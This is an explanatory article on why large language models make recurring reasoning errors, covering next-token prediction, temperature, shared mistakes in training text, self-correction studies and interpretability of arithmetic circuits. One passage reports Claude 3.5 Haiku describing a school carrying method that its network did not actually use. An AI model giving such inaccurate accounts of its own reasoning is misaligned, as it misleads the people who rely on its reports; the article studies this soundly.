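# Pattern-based reasoning errors in large language models and how models can correct them

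## How a language model arrives at a reasoned answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one short piece at a time. It learns to do this by predicting enormous amounts of existing text, so its answers tend towards what is common in similar text. The common answer is usually right. A pattern-based reasoning error happens when a question resembles many others but has a different answer, and the model gives the answer that fits the others.

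Current models have uneven abilities. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Volunteers verified the proof by computer within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That same month, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that models from several companies fail when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of such elementary questions correctly on a single try, so these failures are occasional, and the mug question tests visual perception as much as reasoning. Still,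 we would not expect a person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis to miscount mugs. Part of the explanation is how a model produces an answer.

### From a question to a next word

Take a short arithmetic question: *Mia buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?*

The software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Words can be split in unexpected places. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which can reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. If the answer so far reads "She gets", the model might give "8" a probability of 70 percent and "12" a probability of 15 percent, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens (these figures are invented). The software picks one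 token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that means "stop". This process is called next-token prediction, and language models use it to write everything, including proofs.

Next-word prediction is much older than current models. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that they regularly produced ungrammatical sentences. The pen question shows why they were also very bad at arithmetic. At the end of the question, a trigram model predicts the next word from "she get" alone, without the price or the banknote. Using more words of context was impractical because the amount of text needed grows exponentially with the number of words. A modern network processes the whole question at once and can combine any part of it with any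 other.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the developers run the model over a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the token the writer used. It then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. Memorizing text isn't enough to predict well, because nobody has written down every possible question about pens and banknotes. A network that can subtract will predict such text better than one that can't. But the target is always the token the writer chose, so where most writers make the same mistake, predicting that mistake lowers the training error.

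After pretraining, a model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the pen question, it may well add a second question about pencils, since school worksheets tend to list one exercise after another. Post-training is the further training that teaches it to answer. Developers show the model examples of good replies, have people rate its replies and train it towards the ones they prefer, and set it tasks that a program can score automatically. Each stage of training can introduce its own faults. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), traces recurring errors to the next-token objective, to human mistakes in the pretraining text, and to raters who pass on their own biases.

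The software then picks a token. It could always take the most probable one, but developers usually let it draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the software almost always picks the most probable token, and at a high one it picks less probable tokens more often. So the same model can answer the pen question with "8" on one run and "12" on the next. Temperature doesn't change how the candidates rank, so if a model gives "12" the highest probability, lowering the temperature makes it answer "12" more often.

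### Writing out the steps

A model that must give the change from 20 dollars as its next token has to do the multiplication and the subtraction in one pass through the network. The task is easier if the model first writes *4 pens at 3 dollars cost 12 dollars. 20 minus 12 is 8.* When it reaches the final number, the 12 is already in the text, so only the subtraction remains. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the technique in 2022, when they showed that models solve more problems if the prompt leads them to write out their steps. The steps are ordinary tokens, predicted like any others, and the model has no separate workspace for them, so they become part of the input for whatever follows.

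A model that receives the word DEEPSEEK as four chunks doesn't get the individual letters as input, which makes counting the Ds harder than it looks. Writing a long chain of thought can get around this problem. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, DeepSeek-R1, which does this, counts letters reliably and is better suited to the task than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company that answers more directly.

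R1 is an example of a reasoning model. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning models as trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought before they answer. Roughly, the model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, this favours habits such as splitting a task into parts or trying a second method. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so training also rewards chains that reach the correct answer despite a faulty step.

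Every written step, including a wrong one, feeds the next prediction. If the model writes that 4 pens cost 14 dollars, the most natural continuation is that Mia gets 6 dollars back. The steps may also mostly elaborate an answer the model would have given anyway. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, tested this by asking models to answer each question directly and then again with a full chain of thought. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, 52 percent of the direct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, were wrong. After reasoning, the model gave the same wrong answer in 26 percent of those cases. On MuSR, which asks questions about short narratives, it repeated 62 percent of its wrong answers. A model with ten times as many parameters did about the same, repeating 32 percent on MMLU-Pro and 59 percent on MuSR.

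Reasoning led the model to change most of its wrong first answers on one test, but on the other the model kept most of them. These results aren't enough to conclude that the first answer caused the final one.

The model may get a question wrong both times just because the question is hard, and if a multiple-choice question has few options, a second wrong answer is more likely to match the first.

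### Errors that vary and errors that recur

When a model answers the same question twenty times, its errors may be random or systematic. A random error appears only occasionally, perhaps in one run in ten, while a systematic error recurs run after run, usually as the same wrong answer.

Hägele and colleagues put numbers on the difference by borrowing a formula from statistics, in which error equals bias squared plus variance. Bias is how far the model's average behaviour lies from the right answer, and variance is how much single runs scatter around that average. A simplified version is easy to work through. Score a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. A model that is right on 90 percent of runs has an average score of 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its total error is 0.10. Nine tenths of that error is variance. For a model that is right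 on 10 percent of runs, the variance is again 0.09, but the squared bias is 0.81, which makes up nine tenths of a total error of 0.90. (The paper's main measure works with the probability of each answer option, so that scatter among different wrong options also counts as variance.)

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from models released in 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Model size had a more mixed effect. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, meaning those on which the largest model in the comparison reasoned only briefly, so their remaining mistakes tended to recur. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were less consistent, though this trend was noisier.

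Shen and Yao drew 20 samples per question, kept the questions on which the most frequent answer was wrong, and measured how many of the wrong samples agreed with one another. On many of those questions, all the wrong samples agreed, and agreement was higher in larger models and in models built for reasoning. This is in slight tension with the finding that long reasoning brings more scatter. But the two studies measure different things, and Shen and Yao included only questions on which a wrong answer was the most frequent, which favours questions with one dominant mistake.

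A well-known puzzle shows one reason a wrong answer can recur. A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 1.10 dollars and the pair 1.20. The psychologist Shane Frederick made the puzzle famous in 2005 as part of a short test of reflective thinking. A great many people independently answer 10 cents because 1.10 splits so easily into a dollar and ten cents that they simply subtract the dollar.

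An attractive mistake is a wrong answer that many people, texts or model samples arrive at independently because the problem leads them to it. A model that always miscounts the letters in a word because of how the software splits the word is making a systematic error, but not an attractive mistake, since few people would share it. The bat-and-ball puzzle is now so widely discussed that the right answer is also common in text, so the puzzle works better as an illustration than as a test of current models.

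### Noticing, locating and repairing

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into three abilities: noticing that a solution contains an error, locating the step where it first goes wrong, and producing a better solution. In the bat-and-ball problem, adding the two prices is enough to reveal an error, because 10 cents and 1.10 dollars make 1.20 dollars, not 1.10. Locating the error is harder. The subtraction, 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10, is correct, so rechecking only the arithmetic won't find it. The error is one step earlier, in treating "1 dollar more than the ball" as "1 dollar". Producing a better solution means setting up a different equation.

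Researchers can test these steps separately. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of the locating step in which the experimenters turn a model's reasoning into a numbered list and ask the model for the number of the first step with a critical error, or 0 if it finds none.

Li gave three older models 500 multi-step school word problems, kept the wrong solutions, and asked each model in separate prompts to judge its solutions and to correct them.

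| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed the error | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% |

GPT-3.5 called 82 percent of its wrong solutions wrong but could correct only about a quarter of them. Claude 3 Haiku called hardly any of its wrong solutions wrong, yet corrected a slightly larger share. It could do so because a request for a correction makes a model work through the problem again, and the new attempt can succeed even if the model hasn't identified the original error. Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100 percent on detection. Without knowing how often GPT-3.5 also called correct solutions wrong, we can't tell how much of its score reflects an ability to recognize errors. DeepSeek's 30 errors are also too few to show that it corrects a smaller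 share than the other models.

Hints about the error's location did not reliably help either. When Li gave each model its own guess about which step was faulty, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27 to 16 percent and Claude's from 29 to 13. Li concludes that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's rate in the same results rose, from 5 repairs in 30 to 8. The models' guesses may often have been wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of accurate hints.

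A model can also reject a better answer that it has already produced. Shen and Yao recorded the answer Qwen3-8B favoured partway through its reasoning and its final answer. When the two differed, they showed the model both, without labels and in balanced order, and asked it to choose. It chose the final answer more than 95 percent of the time. When the earlier answer was correct, the model chose it 7 percent of the time on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR. Generating more candidate answers would not have helped in those cases as long as the same model chose among them.

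## How training on common patterns produces both right answers and shared mistakes

If a hundred people answer the same question online, each with a single token, and forty of them are right, a model that learns perfectly from this text will give the right answer a probability of 40 percent. A model that picks its most probable answer will then be right unless at least forty of the other sixty people gave the same wrong answer.

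### Why training reproduces the spread of answers

Pretraining scores each prediction with a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 if the model gave that token 100 percent, 0.69 if it gave 50 percent, and 4.6 if it gave 1 percent. The average penalty is the prediction loss. If a share p(y) of the writers gave the answer y, and the model gives that answer the probability q(y), then the loss on this question is

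loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

The loss is lowest when q(y) equals p(y) for every answer. Any other choice of q adds a penalty of Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is never negative.

Suppose 45 of the 60 wrong writers give the same wrong answer, and the other 15 split evenly over three more. A model that reproduces these shares has a loss of 1.18. A second model that assigns 90 percent probability to the right answer, 7 percent to the shared mistake, and 1 percent to each of the others would be better for anyone who wanted the right answer, but its loss is 1.93. Training would push it back towards the first model, because the loss measures only how well a model predicts what the writers wrote.

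Real models only approximate this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also treats pretraining as estimating a probability distribution over text, and notes that matching the distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. Its analysis implies that a model will make some errors even if its training text contains none, so copying people's mistakes is only one source of error.

### Temperature and the most common answer

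When the model answers, the temperature setting T changes these probabilities. The new probability of an answer is proportional to the old one raised to the power 1/T:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the answers and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability, and at T = 0.25 it takes the fourth power. An answer that was 8 times as probable as another becomes 64 times as probable at T = 0.5 and 4,096 times as probable at T = 0.25.

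Two versions of the hundred-writers example differ only in how the wrong answers are spread. In case A, 40 writers are right and the other 60 are spread over twelve wrong answers, with 5 writers giving each one. In case B, the version above, 40 are right, 45 share one wrong answer, and 15 are spread over three others.

| Temperature | Case A: right answer | Case B: right answer | Case B: shared mistake |
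|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 43% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 38% | 62% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The writers are equally accurate in both cases. In case A the model becomes far more accurate than they are, because no single wrong answer is nearly as common as the right one. In case B lowering the temperature raises accuracy a little at first by removing the three rare answers, but lowering it further replaces right answers with the shared mistake. At a temperature near zero the model gives the wrong answer every time, although 40 percent of the writers gave the right one.

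The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the arithmetic of such votes in 1785, in what is now called his jury theorem. Suppose each juror has a 60 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and the jurors' errors are independent. A majority vote of 11 jurors is then right about 75 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 jurors about 98 percent. If each juror has only a 40 percent chance, the majority vote of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more likely than any other single answer, so 40 percent is enough in case A.

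An attractive mistake breaks the independence assumption. If one writer in case B made the mistake, the next is more likely to have made it too, even if none of the 45 copied from another. Adding more writers of the same kind only makes the wrong verdict more certain.

### Models that outperform their sources

Chess players tend to make different mistakes, so chess is a good place to look for case A. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to continue the written records of games from Lichess, a free chess site. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. The networks received only the moves and results, without the rules, board positions or ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001,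 where a network almost always plays its most probable move, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. The third did not surpass the players it had learned from.

The paper also proves when this can happen. At a temperature of 1, a model that perfectly matches a mixture of players can't beat the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs. At a low temperature it can, if the most common choice does better on average than the best single player. The proof assumes that all the players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data. It uses a slightly different temperature formula, which also selects the most common choice as the temperature approaches zero.

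Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the 1000-rated network's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that a weak player makes many reasonable moves and an occasional blunder, which a vote among players would remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its data were less varied. They did find that moves varied less in stronger players' games, but three networks are too few to establish that explanation. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is different from finding ideas that no player has had.

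The same effect appears with facts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional entities. They then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and made random errors on the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

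In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, each wrong solution contained a random error, drawn from about twelve possibilities on average. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. A model that only matched the frequencies in either version would give 50 percent of the probability to the correct solution and 50 percent to all the possible wrong ones combined.

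The models with 86 million parameters gave the right solution the higher probability in 59 percent of pairs when the wrong solution contained random errors, and in 49 percent when it followed the false rule. When the models always wrote the most probable token, those trained on random errors solved 53 percent of new problems, and those trained on the false rule solved about 36 percent. When 60 percent of the training solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72 percent of pairs. This rose to 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent of the solutions followed the rule.

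The two invented cases would lead us to expect most of this. The 59 percent is a surprise, since matching frequencies would give only 50. Krestnikov first attributed it to compression, because a network can store a correct method once but has to memorize random errors one by one. Two experiments designed to test this explanation failed to support it, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. Smaller models trained on the same text also didn't show the advantage. In a differently built set of problems, the right answer had some advantage over one false rule, so we can't say that a consistent error always competes equally with the right answer.

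### When the right answer is an unlikely piece of text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where anyone could work out the answer by following a rule. One such task is decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 13 percent when it was a jumble of words. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97 percent if the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent if it wasn't.

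Their explanation uses Bayes' rule, according to which

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the cipher text, and the second measures how common the message is in general. A perfect decoder would give every wrong message a fit of zero, so the second factor would make no difference, but a network's estimates are imperfect. To use invented figures, suppose a network gives the right message a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.01, and the wrong message is a thousand times more common in text. The network then rates the wrong message about eleven times as probable as the right one.

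The resulting errors can be very fluent. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" after each letter had been moved 12 places. It answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It had decoded the same sentence perfectly with a shift of 13, which is no easier but is over a hundred times more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers. So accuracy depends on how common the task is as well as how common the answer is. The apocalypse error shows how a model's answer shifts towards common text when its calculation is unreliable, though it isn't an attractive mistake, because few people would make it.

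In these tests, GPT-4 answered without first writing out its steps. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of them with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On the cipher, o1's accuracy rose from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. o1 was much better than GPT-4 at rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for first letters, though it wrote a far longer chain of thought to do so.

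That left little room to see an effect of task frequency, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4 and o1 and may well solve all of these tasks. Still, the comparison between the two shows that training for reasoning greatly raised accuracy without removing the advantage of likely answers.

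A similar bias affects single digits. In many kinds of records, about 30 percent of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found that digits in the published training text of OLMo 2, an open model family, follow this pattern closely. The study then tested six other open models on arithmetic problems whose correct answers contain every digit equally often. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits instead of 10 percent, and 8 and 9 appeared too rarely. The first wrong digit in an incorrect answer was skewed even more towards small values. We would expect this if the frequency of digits in training text mattered most where the model's calculation had failed, but the six models' own training text wasn't available to check.

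### Tracing errors back to the training text

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training text, which makes it hard to trace errors to their source. *HALoGEN* (2025) collected 150,000 outputs from 14 models, traced the false statements in them to training data where it could, and found a mixture of causes. Even when researchers find a related passage, they have to change the text and retrain a model to prove that the passage caused the error.

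In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a mixture of OLMo 2 training text and example comparisons, and tested them throughout training on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but the OLMo 2 text mentions France about three times as often. Early on, the models tended to pick the country they had seen more often. Then they went through a phase of picking whichever country the question named first, or last. They picked the right one only later.

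Choosing the more familiar country is a reasonable heuristic because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often. The correlation between log area and log mentions is 0.62, so a model that has learned nothing about areas will still beat chance by choosing the familiar name. How far the models progressed depended on the number of example comparisons in the training text. When these made up 0.01 percent of the text or less, the models never learned to compare areas and stayed with the position rule. At 0.1 percent they went through all three phases, and at 1 percent they moved straight from the familiar name to the right answer.

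The researchers also evened out how often the text mentioned each country. The first phase became much weaker and the right answer emerged sooner, which is good evidence that the uneven mentions caused the early errors. With ordinary text, accuracy was still higher late in training when the right answer was also the more familiar name. OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the phases in the same order, although some phases were missing for some tasks and sizes.

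*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) further trained already trained models on 4,000 sentences that paired a cue with two competing candidates. The more often the text paired the cue with the wrong candidate, the more the models favoured that candidate. This happened in all nine runs, but the effect was about ten times as large in Mistral's Ministral as in Meta's Llama.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to give a wrong answer if that answer is more famous. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two scientists, then added a fact to each that ruled out one of them. A simple example from the paper describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the options. A model may choose Einstein despite the "not" because Einstein and special relativity occur together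 so often.

In the paper's mathematical model of this error, a language model gives the wrong answer when that answer's association is sufficiently more common in the training text. This result rests on the strong assumption that nothing else in the question changes the relative odds of the two candidates. The paper acknowledges that a language model can avoid the error if it has seen the two together and learned which one matters in which context.

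In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist in 24 percent of cases. In 61 percent of those errors, it had correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact, so missing knowledge can't explain most of them. Fame, measured by the views, length and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page, can't explain them either. Every model tested made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Claude's error rate was 17 percent in those cases and 34 percent in the rest.

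Hu and colleagues conclude that the deciding factor is how strongly a scientist is associated with a particular prize, post or field. This is plausible, but they couldn't count those associations because they had no access to the models' training text. Alternatively, models may have learned more about famous people, which would make those people easier to rule out.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested the role of token frequency in cases where a model had failed to give a known answer. The researchers removed the part of the model's internal state that correlates with token frequency. This shifted the model's choices towards rarer tokens, but it recovered the right answer in only 1.7 to 5.4 percent of the failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1 percent for a random change of the same size. In newer Qwen3 models, it did no better than the random change. Even without the wrong answer's advantage,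 the model usually still lacked enough support for the right one.

### Popular misconceptions, then and now

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is the best-known test of mistakes that many people share. It asks questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The large models of the time were much less truthful than people. The paper called their errors imitative falsehoods and predicted that making models larger was unlikely to help. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which reviews tasks on which larger models do worse, recounts that larger models were less likely than smaller ones to answer correctly. The loss argument suggests that this happens because a larger network predicts its training text more accurately, including the misconceptions in it.

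The review attributes this result to "unwanted imitation", and distinguishes it from cases where a strong habit overrides an instruction. In one such case, a prompt swaps the meanings of two built-in Python functions, and larger models write worse code than smaller ones because they keep using the functions in the ordinary way.

These results describe models from before 2023, and more recent comparisons with people reach different conclusions. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found people more gullible than models about popular beliefs such as the idea that a polygraph reliably detects lies. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested myths about autism and found that models gave wrong responses 44.8 percent of the time and people 36.2 percent. About a fifth of the people had a close relationship with someone with autism, which may have helped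 them.

The models in the autism study did better on myths that scientists have widely debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. This fits the frequency account quite well. A famous myth attracts so many corrections that the correction can become the common answer, while a lesser-known one may circulate without them. But neither study counted myths and corrections in the training text, so this explanation is a guess.

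### When the most common answer loses

The invented example treats all hundred writers as one group, but the text around a question often indicates what kind of person is writing, and the model's prediction depends on this. Suppose that 20 of the writers in case B posted on a forum for mathematicians, where 18 were right and 2 made the shared mistake. Of the other 80, 22 were right, 43 made the shared mistake and 15 gave other answers, so the totals are the same as before. The best prediction now gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent if the question reads like a post on that forum, and 27.5 percent if it reads like the other posts. In the forum case, a low temperature makes the right answer nearly certain.

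Abreu and colleagues also simulated experts with a few specialities each, who were mostly right about those and often wrong about everything else. Even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. The second condition matters because if experts write just as much about topics they misunderstand, the model can't use the topic to identify reliable experts.

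Often nobody has asked the exact question before, so the model has to rely on text that is similar in some way. A new sum, for example, resembles other sums with the same digits, and it also resembles every worked example of addition. The model can get the sum right, even if it appears nowhere in the training text, by using a procedure learned from the worked examples, but if it relies on an irrelevant resemblance, it can give a common answer to a different question.

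Post-training changes the odds more directly, because much of it rewards correct answers instead of common ones. In case B, the shared mistake leads the right answer by only 45 to 40, so raising the right answer's odds against it by a little more than an eighth would reverse the result at low temperature. If the lead were 90 to 5, the same increase would make no difference that a user could see. So post-training should remove mistakes with a narrow lead more easily than those with a large one, unless it specifically targets mistakes with a large lead.

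This difference between the two stages of training also underlies an objection to much of the research on reasoning errors. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that we shouldn't treat the output of a base model, one that has only been through pretraining, as an attempt at a right answer. Take the text "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, it doesn't follow that Ann had lunch. A model could produce both conclusions with one simple rule, which is to find the name that has appeared only once and repeat it with the words that came after it.

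The researchers tested 13 base models on 7,600 texts of each kind, and most models usually gave the completion that this rule predicts, whether or not it was valid. They argue that calling the invalid completions fallacies assumes the model was trying to reason correctly, when its training only rewarded likely text. A good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a base model that continues a question in this way is predicting the text well.

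They concede that the boundary is blurred, because developers often mix questions with correct answers into pretraining. Their argument is compatible with the frequency account, since in both a base model reproduces likely text. But it limits what we can infer from some of the experiments above. Krestnikov's models and the models that compared countries had no post-training, so their results show where a model's probabilities come from, but not how often a finished assistant makes such mistakes. GPT-4, o1 and the models that mixed up scientists had all learned to answer questions, so their errors are harder to excuse as plausible continuations.

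## What the network computes when it solves a problem

A model that gets a sum right may have learned a general method for adding, learned many rough rules that together give the right answer, or memorized the sum. The answer is the same in each case, so researchers look inside the network while it works and change parts of it to see how the answer changes.

The network consists of layers, and each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from one place in the text to another, for example from a number to the equals sign after it. Each neuron processes the information at a single place and becomes active when that information fits a particular pattern. An active neuron can raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. The network then converts the final scores, called logits, into probabilities. A circuit is a small set of heads and neurons that together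 produce most of the network's performance on one task.

### Rough rules that add up to an exact answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =" when they have to give the answer as the very next token. To find which parts of a model matter, the researchers ran it on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the activity of one part. They then ran the model on "226 − 68 =" and replaced that part's activity with the recording. The part mattered if this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely.

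In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, only a few attention heads mattered much. They copied the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network computed the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get most answers right.

Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One became active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others became active when a number had a certain remainder, for example when the first number was even. The researchers sorted 91 percent of the most important neurons into types like these.

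This example shows how such rules can combine to give 158 for 226 − 68. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is real, but the other two rules and all the scores are invented. The result must be around 160, since 226 is roughly 230 and 68 is roughly 70. It must end in 8, because a number ending in 6 minus a number ending in 8 ends in 8. It must also leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, because 226 leaves 1 and 68 leaves 2.

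| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder of 2 after division by 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 168 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 155 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 188 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 148 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, though no single rule is enough to identify it. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7, so a lead of 2 points makes 158 about 7.4 times as probable as 168. If the third rule fails to respond, 158, 168 and 178 tie on 6 points, and the model's answer may well be off by 10 or 20.

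To check that the real neurons work together like this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that fit the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. The model still got many answers right, partly because the remaining rules still supported them. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from several types that all fit the same problem.

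They also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so the errors don't seem to come from too few rules applying. But those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. In the example, this would be like the remainder rule not responding when it should.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorized answers. All four models process a number like 226 as one token, though, and the researchers acknowledge that models that process digits separately might work differently. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) shows that this kind of network can also learn a more exact method. The researchers trained a small network to add six-digit numbers accurately and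 worked out the algorithm it had learned. They then copied the relevant parts into a second network, which used them for both addition and subtraction. Both networks were trained only on arithmetic, whereas a general model is trained on arithmetic mixed in with many other kinds of text.

### The method a model uses and the method it describes

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits and the memorized fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

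The researchers had traced these paths in a simplified copy of the network, so they tested the paths by changing the real network. When they suppressed the parts that represent a last digit of 6, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The account therefore explains much of the calculation but not all of it.

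They also asked Claude how it had found the answer. It described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this in the network, which had used the same two paths as before. The mismatch isn't very surprising, because Claude learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and most of them carry the 1. But it learned to calculate through training that rewarded any internal process that made the right next token more probable.

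This doesn't make written steps useless, because steps that a model writes before its answer can still affect it. An explanation written afterwards can't.

The model also uses the parts that handle 6 + 9 outside written sums. They became active when it was completing a table of astronomical measurements and had to predict when a period of about 39 minutes would end if it started at minute 6. They also helped it predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal that first appeared in 1960. That volume came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the parts for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. So even a narrow rule about last digits can be general enough to work wherever the model needs to add.

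### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

Nikankin and colleagues found their circuit using only problems that the models had solved correctly. The circuit accounted for 96 percent of Llama 3's performance on such problems, but we can't tell from this result whether it would make the same mistakes as the full model.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this for circuits previously found in several models. One well-studied task uses GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The researchers let only the circuit process the sentence and replaced the activity of the rest of the model with an average. Four circuits, each found by a different method, agreed with the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the sentences the full model got right, but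 on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong.

There were only two names to choose from, so a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the right answer. The circuits therefore got most of these sentences right, although the full model had got them wrong.

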